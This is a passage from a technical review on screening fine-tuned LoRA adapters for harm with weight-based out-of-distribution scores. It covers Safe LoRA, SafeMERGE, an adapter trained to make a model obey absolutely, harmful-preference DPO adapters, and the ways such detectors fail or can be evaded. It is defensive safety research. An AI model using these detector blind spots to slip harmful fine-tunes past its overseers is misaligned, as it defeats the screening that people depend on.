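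In the original tests, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness score from 1.058 to 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and *Safe LoRA* lowered it to 1.055. The method replaced the update in every layer. The repaired model's scores for harmfulness and general usefulness were almost identical to those of the original model, so the method may simply have removed most of the adapter's effect.

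A second test is more informative because the adapter had also learned to summarize dialogue. It was trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the 100 harmful examples. Replacing about 11% of the layers reduced harmfulness from 2.63 to 1.297, while the summary score fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%. The original model had scored 34% on summaries.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) use the same cosine to choose layers but repair them differently. They train a second adapter on safe responses to harmful requests. In each layer where the cosine is below the threshold, they replace the update with a weighted average of the original update and the safe one. The table shows their results for four models fine-tuned on GSM8K. They measured harmful compliance on a set of requests called DirectHarm, using Llama Guard to classify the responses.

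| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after SafeMERGE | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 27.4% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.2% | 78.5% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 72.9% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0% | 78.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% |

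SafeMERGE reduced harmful compliance in all four models with almost no loss of accuracy. But the safe adapter was trained specifically to reduce harmful compliance, so the improvement doesn't show that the cosine had identified harmful layers.

A comparison with Euclidean distance is more relevant to OOD scoring. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers of Llama-3.1 by distance instead of cosine, harmful compliance fell only to 17.4%, and accuracy fell to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% before fine-tuning. Qwen-2 showed the same pattern. They argue that distance doesn't separate how much a model has changed from whether it has changed in an unsafe direction. The experiment supports choosing layers by direction, but it doesn't test whether either measure can rank different adapters by harm.

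Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the underlying assumption more directly. They fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful responses, and measured the share of each update's squared norm that lay along the main directions of alignment training. The share was about the same for both kinds of update. For an exact projection, this share is the square of the cosine between the update and its projection, so that cosine would not have separated them either.

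Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful responses, then removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. They conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general, not just safety.

The published results are also hard to compare. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out that the tests of Safe LoRA and a related method, SaLoRA, used different harmful questions, judges, and fine-tuning layers and settings. Djuhera and colleagues compared several methods, including Safe LoRA, under the same conditions, but only in their own setup.

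Vishnubhotla and colleagues retested Safe LoRA on four models and four datasets, with mixed results. For Llama-8B trained on GSM8K, the safest version reduced harmful responses from 6.9% to 2.5% but also reduced accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. A version chosen for accuracy kept it at 67.8% and still reduced harmful responses to 3.2%. For Qwen-8B trained on science questions, even the safest version increased harmful responses from 5.7% to 6.6% and reduced accuracy by 10 points.

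Some of the measurements are doubtful because models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard rated many of these answers as unsafe. Paul found the same problem with meaningless repetition.

### Scores for merges and measured harm

A limited search found no study that correlates an OOD score for a merge of several adapters with measured harm. Paul reports a correlation between a weight-based score and harmful compliance, but only for single adapters.

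Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, though they measured harm and did not compute an OOD score. They trained one adapter on 30 instructions that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to obey its user absolutely, and another to refuse harmful requests. They merged the two, giving the safety adapter a weight of λ and the obedience adapter 1 − λ. GPT-4 rated the responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage with the worst rating. The norms are calculated rather than measured, assuming that the two updates are orthogonal and each has norm 1.

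| Weight of the safety adapter, λ | Calculated norm of the merged update | Responses with the worst rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 44.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 32.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 2.0% |

The norm and the harm fall together, so their rank correlation is 1. But the norm is a poor guide to the amount of harm. It falls by 9% between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, where harm barely changes, and by only 5% between 0.3 and 0.4, where harm almost disappears. The norm is also symmetrical around λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.6 the safety adapter would have the larger weight, but the merged norm would be 0.72, the same as at λ = 0.4. At λ = 1 the safety adapter alone would have a norm of 1.00, the same as the obedience adapter alone. Gudipudi and colleagues did not report harm at these higher weights. At λ = 0.4 the merged model was already refusing harmless requests that sounded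 harmful.

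## Why out-of-distribution detection fails in neural networks

Researchers have tested OOD scores far more thoroughly on inputs than on adapters. A detector of unusual inputs and a host's weight score have much the same task. Both learn from normal examples alone and then have to identify examples from a different distribution. The inputs are usually small photographs, so mistakes are easy to see.

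### House numbers that scored as more normal than photographs

One obvious detector is a generative model trained on normal images. Some generative models can compute a probability density p(x), or likelihood, for any image x. Training raises the likelihood of the training images, so images of other things should get a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a generative model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), then trained it on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits). The table reports results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided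 by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images from the same collection | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

An image in CIFAR-10 or SVHN has 3,072 values, so the gap in the first row adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on.

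Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave SVHN images systematically higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so a few odd images can't explain the error. The same error occurred in two other kinds of generative model, and stopping Glow's training early would not have prevented it. It did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.083 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, far below the 0.5 expected from random scoring.

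### Why the most probable point can be untypical

When researchers sampled images from the CIFAR-10 model, none looked like house numbers. So a model can assign very high density to an image it would almost never generate. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that this happens because of how density and volume interact in high dimensions.

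In a normal distribution over lists of 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin, where every number is 0, but samples almost never fall near it. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares, each with mean 1, so it is close to 1,000, and the distance is close to √1000, or 31.6. Nearly all samples lie between 29 and 34. The density at the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a distance of 31.6, but the region near the origin has too little volume to contain many samples, because doubling the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions multiplies its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

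The thin shell that contains nearly all the samples is the distribution's typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flagging inputs outside it, whether their likelihood is too high or too low. Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if the absolute difference between that average and the training data's average exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from normal images held out of training. For a single input in the 1,000-dimensional example, the difference is ½|1000 − r²|, where r is the distance from the origin. It is 0 in the middle of the shell and 500 at the origin.

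With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten, but only about 1% of batches of new CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs, it flagged only about 20% of batches even when each contained 150 images. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes the two CIFAR collections' categories as similar but disjoint, which weakens Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation that the test did badly because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100.

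The test also failed completely for Glow trained on photographs of celebrities. CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new celebrity photographs did. Results also depended on the model. When models trained on clothes were tested on batches of 25 pictures of letters, the test flagged every batch for two kinds of model and 1% of batches for a third. A host judging one uploaded adapter has a further problem because its batch contains only that adapter.

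Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that "typical" depends on what one measures. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a list of 1,000 ones lies exactly √1000 from the origin, so it looks typical by distance. But its numbers average 1, while the average for a real sample is nearly always within 0.1 of zero. Judged by the average, the list of ones is extremely unusual and the origin looks typical. Someone has to choose which measure to use, because the normal data alone don't determine which one matters.

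### Simple images and background pixels

Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is. They started with images of random noise, which had very low likelihoods under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. They then averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour, and the likelihood rose as the images got simpler. They also measured each image's complexity by its compressed file size. Across a dozen image collections, the correlation between this size and likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so a file-compression program would have given almost the same results as the neural network.

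Their repair subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's score, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 bits when compressed, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.9. Subtracting the compressed size from the model's gives −1.0 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, so the house number now looks more unusual.

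Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) give a related explanation in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Much of an input is background that barely helps identify where the input came from but still contributes to its likelihood. For a model trained on pictures of clothes, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and handwritten digits scored so high because of their black backgrounds.

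Ren and colleagues found the same problem in DNA. They trained a sequence model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria and tested whether its likelihood could pick out fragments from classes discovered years later. The AUROC was 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria and doesn't reliably show whether a class is new.

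To cancel the background, they trained a second model on a copy of the training data with some of the letters or pixel values replaced at random. This destroys distinctive patterns but leaves background statistics largely intact. The new score is the likelihood ratio log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the second model's density. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The table shows how much both fixes helped.

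| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Repair | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Complexity, with Glow | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Complexity, with Glow | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Complexity, with PixelCNN++ | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | Complexity, with PixelCNN++ | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Likelihood ratio | 0.095 | 0.930 |
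| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Likelihood ratio | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | Likelihood ratio | 0.626 | 0.755 |

Both repairs almost eliminate the failures that prompted them, but they help much less when the unfamiliar data resemble the normal data. The 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates how well the score detects unfamiliar images, because the same score gave 0.618 for new images from CIFAR-10 itself, where the ideal is 0.5. Ren and colleagues also chose their settings using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods that train a network on perturbed inputs fail for some unfamiliar datasets.

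### Would a better density model help?

Poor models are part of the explanation for these failures. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that a model of the wrong form can give its highest likelihood to a very unusual input. For example, if half the data lie close to −1 and half close to 1, a single normal distribution fitted to them has its peak at 0, where there are no data.

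But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show that even a perfect model could fail. If new data come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P is

−KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous sections, which measures how badly the model fits the new data. The second is the entropy of the new data, which measures how varied and unpredictable they are and does not depend on the model. Suppose photographs have an entropy of 3.0 bits per dimension and a divergence of 0.4, for a total of 3.4 bits. Images of house numbers might have an entropy of 1.3 and a divergence of 1.1, for a total of 2.4. The model fits the house numbers worse but still gives them a higher likelihood because they are much less varied.

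This also explains why likelihood ratios help. Both models' average log-likelihoods contain the same H(Q), so subtracting one from the other cancels it. This leaves the difference between two divergences, which depends on the choice of the second model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor models probably contribute too. If house numbers could never occur in the distribution of photographs, a perfect model of photographs would give them a density of zero.

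Li and colleagues go further and argue that p(x), the density of normal data, is the wrong quantity. To decide whether x came from elsewhere, a detector needs to compare how probable x is under the other distribution with how probable it is under the normal one, and p(x) gives only the latter. In their example, normal data have mean 0, unfamiliar data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector with the exact density of the normal data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking inputs by their value, with higher values treated as more unfamiliar, gives 0.92. A model of the normal data would produce this second ranking if its mean were infinitely far below zero, even though it would describe the normal data very poorly.

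They found the same conflict in practice. They fitted normal distributions to one image classifier's features for each training class, as the Mahalanobis distance does, then deliberately worsened the fit by gradually replacing the estimated covariance matrix with a trivial one. Detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step. A modern diffusion model trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) was very poor at detecting pictures of textures, although it did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

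### Detectors that answer a different question

Most detectors for neural networks don't model density. They use a classifier that someone has trained for another purpose, and the main target of Li and colleagues is this approach. Their argument has four steps:

1. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes and has no reason to learn others.
2. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Uncertainty-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about the label.
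3. An input from another distribution can have familiar features or receive a confident label, and a normal input can be hard to label.
4. No scoring rule can recover information that the features lack. Where the features do contain it, a detector that has seen only normal data can't tell which features matter.

One test of the first step used a classifier trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which labelled 95% of new images correctly. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect photographs of dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. In a similar test, a classifier trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence.

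A classifier's uncertainty can be a misleading sign that an image is out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose even though the photographs are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could separate these photographs from out-of-distribution ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Classifiers also labelled out-of-distribution pictures of stripes so confidently that detection was no better than chance. Across 14 classifiers and three collections of out-of-distribution images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted 66.5% of out-of-distribution ones.

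Measuring uncertainty about the model itself doesn't solve this. One popular method trains several classifiers and treats disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But the classifiers should disagree less as the amount of normal training data grows, even though there are no fewer unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier more data, a detector based on this kind of uncertainty got worse.

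### Separating missing information from ignored information

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from the features by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both normal and unfamiliar images. Real OOD detectors don't have such labels for the unfamiliar images they will encounter. The oracle used features from four ImageNet classifiers, and on the harder collections it could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear oracle might do better, but the error shows that useful information was missing from the features or hard to extract. Even with features from a much larger model pretrained on internet images, the error on the hardest collection was over 5%.

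In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much information the detectors did not use. They applied principal component analysis to both normal and unfamiliar features, kept between 32 and 256 components, and chose the number that gave the best result. On average, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC more than 10 percentage points higher on these components than on the full set of features.

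Extra features can hide a large difference in a single feature. Suppose normal inputs have 100 independent features with standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ only in that one feature is 4 higher. Squared distance from the normal mean on that feature alone separates the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. Over all 100 features, the average squared distance is 100 for normal inputs and 116 for unfamiliar ones, but chance variation in the other 99 features typically shifts the total by about 14 in either direction. This lowers the AUROC to about 0.77.

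Features chosen to detect one kind of unfamiliar input did not transfer to others. For one classifier, the 32 components that helped detect one collection of unfamiliar images made detection of textures, plants and animals much worse. Two published methods that use only normal data to reduce the effect of irrelevant features improved detection little or not at all for the stronger classifiers. This is the most important result for adapter screening because the best features depend on the anomalies to be detected, and the host has no examples of those in advance.

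### What would make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask when any algorithm could succeed at OOD detection. The algorithm sees only normal examples, and it knows what kinds of normal and unfamiliar distributions are possible but not which ones it faces. Detection is learnable if, given enough examples, the algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error with arbitrarily high probability. It is uniformly learnable if the same number of examples is enough for every possible case.

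| Assumption | Learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and unfamiliar data never overlap | No | No |
| There is a minimum gap between them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and the normal region has no dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
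| As in the row above, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No, even if the normal region has a limited size |

In the first row, no input can be both normal and unfamiliar, so a perfect rule exists, but the algorithm can't always learn it. Any finite set of normal data leaves spaces between the examples, and the algorithm can't tell whether those spaces contain more normal data or something else. If the minimum distance between normal and unfamiliar inputs is known, the algorithm can accept every input within that distance of a normal example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer normal ones as it sees more examples.

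The number of examples needed can be impractically large. If 20 features each range over ten times the gap, covering the whole range takes more than 10²⁰ examples. Real data usually occupy a tiny part of such a range, which may be why detectors often work better than the theory suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri present their results as more encouraging than earlier theory, and they suggest that real benchmarks may have helpful properties of this kind. A host needs to know whether harmful adapters lie at a distance from harmless ones in the chosen features, but the theory assumes this separation and can't establish it.

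### The case for OOD detection

Detectors often work well when unfamiliar inputs are very different from the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on house numbers and detected other kinds of image using only its confidence, achieving an average AUROC of 0.98. In the DNA experiment, new bacteria were easier to detect the more they differed genetically from the known ones. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.942 for telling digits from clothes but 0.525 for telling new bacteria from known ones, possibly because the new classes were scattered among the known ones in the bacterial family tree. Salimbeni and colleagues saw the same pattern with their medical language model.

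Some apparent detection failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark had placed a class from the training data in its "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper describes its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, which concerns benchmarks without such errors.

Newer and larger models have not removed the problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 detectors on eight image models, using unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, even the best detector for each model accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. Researchers could partly address this in models that connect images with text by giving them a list of words for things that don't belong. For six of the eight such models, this beat the best standard score by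 1.4 to 8.7 points. The choice of words mattered a great deal, so the improvement came from telling the detector something about what to look for.

Outlier exposure generalizes this idea. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers to make low-confidence predictions on a large, varied collection of other images or texts, then tested them on kinds of outliers absent from training. The table shows the average AUROC.

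| Normal data | Before outlier exposure | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Questions sorted by type | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The outliers used in training could differ from the test cases, as long as they were varied and realistic. Exposure to ordinary photographs made a classifier of house numbers better at detecting emojis. Training on random noise produced no improvement that generalised, and ten outlier classes worked less well than 30. Outlier exposure only partly corrected the reversed likelihoods. For a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.158 to 0.758.

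Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure improved detection in most of their tests, though not with handwritten digits. However, the classifier's accuracy fell by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as blurred photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen their settings so that accuracy on normal images barely changed. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments used different outliers and training procedures, and the larger loss occurred on altered images. This loss of accuracy matters less for a host, because its detector has no other task.

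Adding an explicit "other" class has similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The classifier put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another sensible response is to specify which differences the detector should flag. One application may need it to flag new kinds of object but ignore blur, while another needs the reverse, and a single general measure of difference can't serve both. Suppose half of a photo collection shows dogs of 1,000 breeds and half shows cats of ten breeds, with the breeds equally common within each species. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breed frequencies makes every dog look unusual, while a model of species frequencies gives dogs and cats equal probability.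 Li and colleagues use this example to argue that a detector should use only the features that matter for the decision, and that someone has to specify those features.

Language models have received less attention, though the available results are similar. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of normal sentence pairs also accepted about 95% of pairs drawn from image captions and between 83% and 88% of pairs drawn from a question-answering dataset. Outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of a small word-level language model from 0.812 to 0.992. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents a detector for text that can use any number of outlier examples, including none.

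### Which failures apply to adapters

Some of these failures come from how the score is calculated, so they apply equally to numerical descriptions of adapters. If a host describes each adapter by 1,000 independent features scaled to unit variance, and scores it by its distance from the average, normal adapters will score about 31.6. An adapter exactly at the average will get the lowest possible score, even though it resembles none of them. Averaging several adapters can move a merged model towards that point. The host could flag scores that are too low as well as too high, but this would not help with adapters that are unusual in ways the distance doesn't capture.

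The entropy argument also applies to adapters. The squared Mahalanobis distance is, apart from constants, the negative logarithm of a normal density. A group of similar harmful adapters near the average would therefore score as more typical than the harmless ones, just as images of house numbers did. Whether harmful adapters form such groups has to be tested experimentally.

Irrelevant features are a particular problem for adapters, because an adapter's update has so many of them. They are why the harmless pollen adapter in the second section got a higher out-of-distribution score than the abusive one. Learnability theory also applies, because a host that has only harmless adapters can't learn from them where the harmful ones will be.

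Whether the other failures affect weight scoring needs separate evidence. A distance computed directly from weights involves no class labels, so an uncertain label can't be mistaken for an unfamiliar input. The overlap between cats and dogs could recur in a learned encoder, such as the one Han and colleagues built, if its training didn't require it to represent the harmful content. The bias toward simple images might have a counterpart in small or briefly trained updates, but the image experiments can't show this, and their error rates don't predict the rates for adapters.

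Research that connects weights with OOD detection can be less direct evidence about adapter harm than it appears. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adjusted the strongest singular component of an image classifier's weights. With one common score, this raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers as OOD from 0.835 to 0.884, while results with the Mahalanobis distance were mixed. The experiment shows that leading components affect how a model responds to unfamiliar images. But it scores images rather than weights, so it doesn't show that a model with unusual leading components is harmful.

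Outlier exposure could be applied to adapters by training the detector on a wide variety of unusual ones. The image results suggest that these would have to be real adapters trained on many subjects, because adding noise to ordinary examples did not work. Some would also have to share the relevant features of harmful adapters, or the detector might miss the harmful ones, like the classifier that had seen cups and skyscrapers but not hamsters.

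## Whether scores track harmful content and harmful compliance

Three studies from 2026 compare scores for individual adapters with harm or a lawful proxy for it. Paul measured harmful compliance in language models. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to detect image adapters specialised for adult content and for child sexual abuse material. Africa and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained only harmless image adapters and used the apparent age of people in the training images as a proxy.

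Most of the scores in these studies come from supervised detectors. These scores show how much information about harm an adapter contains, but an OOD score might still miss that information. Only Africa and colleagues tested both kinds of score on the same adapters.

### A drift score and harmful compliance

Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Some came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Others came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one of two answers to the same prompt more likely relative to the other.

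| Adapters | Number | Method | Mean harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | 0.112 |
| Harmful | 8 | DPO towards the more harmful answer | 0.266 |
| Unhelpful | 6 | DPO towards the less helpful answer | 0.153 |
| Steered | 10 | Direct calculation, with no training | No valid result |
| Left over from a pilot | 4 | DPO | Not in the main analyses |

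A logistic regression learned to separate the healthy adapters from the others using the size, shape and direction features described earlier. It outputs a drift score between 0 and 1, and it classified all 11 test adapters correctly. Across the 24 adapters in the table's first three groups, the drift score correlated with harmful compliance at ρ = 0.72, above the 0.60 Paul had set in advance as the threshold for success.

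The difference between the two groups could produce the observed ρ of 0.72 even if the score had no link to the amount of harm within either group. If the 14 DPO adapters all ranked above the 10 healthy ones on both measures, and the order within each group were random, the expected ρ would be 0.73.

The classifier had probably been trained on at least 13 of the 24 adapters, since its test set contained only 11, so the 24 were not a fresh test either.

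### Training method as a rival explanation

Every healthy adapter in this comparison was trained with supervised fine-tuning, and all the others were trained with DPO. A detector could have separated the groups just as well if it detected only differences between the training methods. This is a serious possibility because the direction features measure how closely an update aligns with the average healthy adapter, which is also the average supervised one.

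The unhelpful adapters are the best check on this explanation. Their drift scores were near 0.999, like those of the harmful adapters, but their harmful compliance was only 0.041 above the healthy average, less than the 0.10 Paul had set in advance as a meaningful rise. With GPT-4o as the second judge, the rise was 0.028. Within this group, drift scores increased consistently with training length (ρ = 1.000), but harmful compliance had no clear relationship with it (ρ = 0.37).

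Paul attributes this to the choice of test, since a set of harmful requests can't measure a loss of helpfulness. That is a reasonable defence of the score as a detector of bad training in general, but a host screening for harmful compliance would have flagged six adapters that showed little sign of it.

Paul's experiment lacked two control groups that would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of harmful training data: adapters trained with DPO on ordinary preferences, and adapters trained on harmful answers with supervised fine-tuning. If harmless DPO adapters also scored near 0.999, the drift score would mostly detect DPO.

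Other experiments show that training methods do leave distinct marks on weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters for eight language models on school mathematics problems. In their form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Reinforcement learning concentrated the updates' strength in fewer directions at every learning rate they tried. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems spread the strength over more directions at intermediate learning rates, after about 25 training steps.

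Liu and colleagues traced the difference to one step, subtracting the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward. Suppose the model writes four answers and three are correct. Without the subtraction, training weights the answers 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the wrong answer has no effect. With it, the weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, so training also pushes the model away from the wrong answer. When they trained adapters on identical sets of answers with and without the subtraction, only the adapters trained with it resembled the reinforcement learning adapters. DPO also pushes the model toward one answer and away from another, so DPO adapters may resemble them too, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

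All these adapters were trained on mathematics. If a host's reference population consisted of adapters trained with supervised fine-tuning, a score based on effective rank could rate a harmless adapter trained with reinforcement learning as unusual.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, ran an experiment closer to the missing control. It fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small language model. One run used DPO on real preferences. A second used the same prompts and answers but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The table gives the stable rank as a fraction of its maximum.

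| Update | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 |
| DPO with real preferences | 0.053 |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped | 0.055 |
| Random noise | 0.436 |

The model trained on real preferences chose the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs, and the control did so in 51%, about chance. Yet their updates had almost the same shape. The supervised run differed from both, but it also used different data and a different starting model, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

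The direction of the weight updates carried slightly more information. The cosine between the updates from two real DPO runs was 0.084, while the cosines between those updates and the control's were 0.040 and 0.001. The overlap of leading directions, which ignores sign, was nearly the same for the two real runs (0.28) as for a real run and the control (0.27). Sign matters for detecting harmful preferences because swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the training signal. Altaf had only one control run, and the real runs shared 16% of their training pairs, so the evidence that direction reflects what a model has learned to prefer is still weak.

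Activations also differ by training method. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal patterns that accompany two faults, repetitive text and agreeing too readily with users. Supervised fine-tuning altered these patterns substantially, while reward-based training changed the behaviour but left the patterns mostly in place. A host therefore can't assume that a response score is unaffected by the training method.

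Paul's comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters holds the method constant, and the features separated the two groups perfectly, but the test set had only five adapters. The groups also learned from different conversations, because the dataset has separate sections for harmlessness and helpfulness. The classifier may have detected the topic of the conversations rather than which answers the model had learned to prefer.

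### Size, training length and harm

In Paul's study, the simplest feature, the Frobenius norm of the update, had the highest correlation with harm. Among the eight harmful adapters, its ρ with harmful compliance was about 0.99. Paul labels this result exploratory because it was not a hypothesis set in advance.

Training length probably accounts for most of the link between update norm and harmful compliance. Longer training produced larger updates and more harmful compliance (ρ = 0.986), though compliance leveled off at the two longest training lengths. Among the unhelpful adapters, longer training also produced larger updates, but harmful compliance did not clearly rise. The norm could therefore help a host estimate how harmful an adapter is only if the host already knew that the adapter had learned to prefer harmful answers.

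*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same objection to size as Djuhera and colleagues, and reports that fine-tuning on harmless data gradually moves the weights towards directions associated with dangerous behaviour. If so, many ordinary adapters would have a small harmful component, and direction would separate them from harmful adapters only by degree.

An OOD score based on the norm could also be the same for a barely harmful adapter and a very harmful one, because it measures distance from the normal size. In Paul's pilot, the norm of the most harmful adapter, trained for 600 steps, was within 4% of the healthy average. The norm kept rising with training, so its distance from the healthy average would probably shrink until about 600 steps and then grow, whereas harmful compliance mostly rose. Because of this problem, Paul switched from asking whether an adapter looked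 abnormal to asking what it had been trained to do.

The pilot also shows how much the results depend on the measure of harm. A set of 15 scenarios designed to reveal flattery of the user ranked the same adapters almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.083. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar problem with larger tests. After they fine-tuned Llama-8B on mathematics problems, it scored as safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. Paul's correlations rest on one set of harmful requests and mainly on one small judge, so another test could change them.

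### Adapters made by an unfamiliar method

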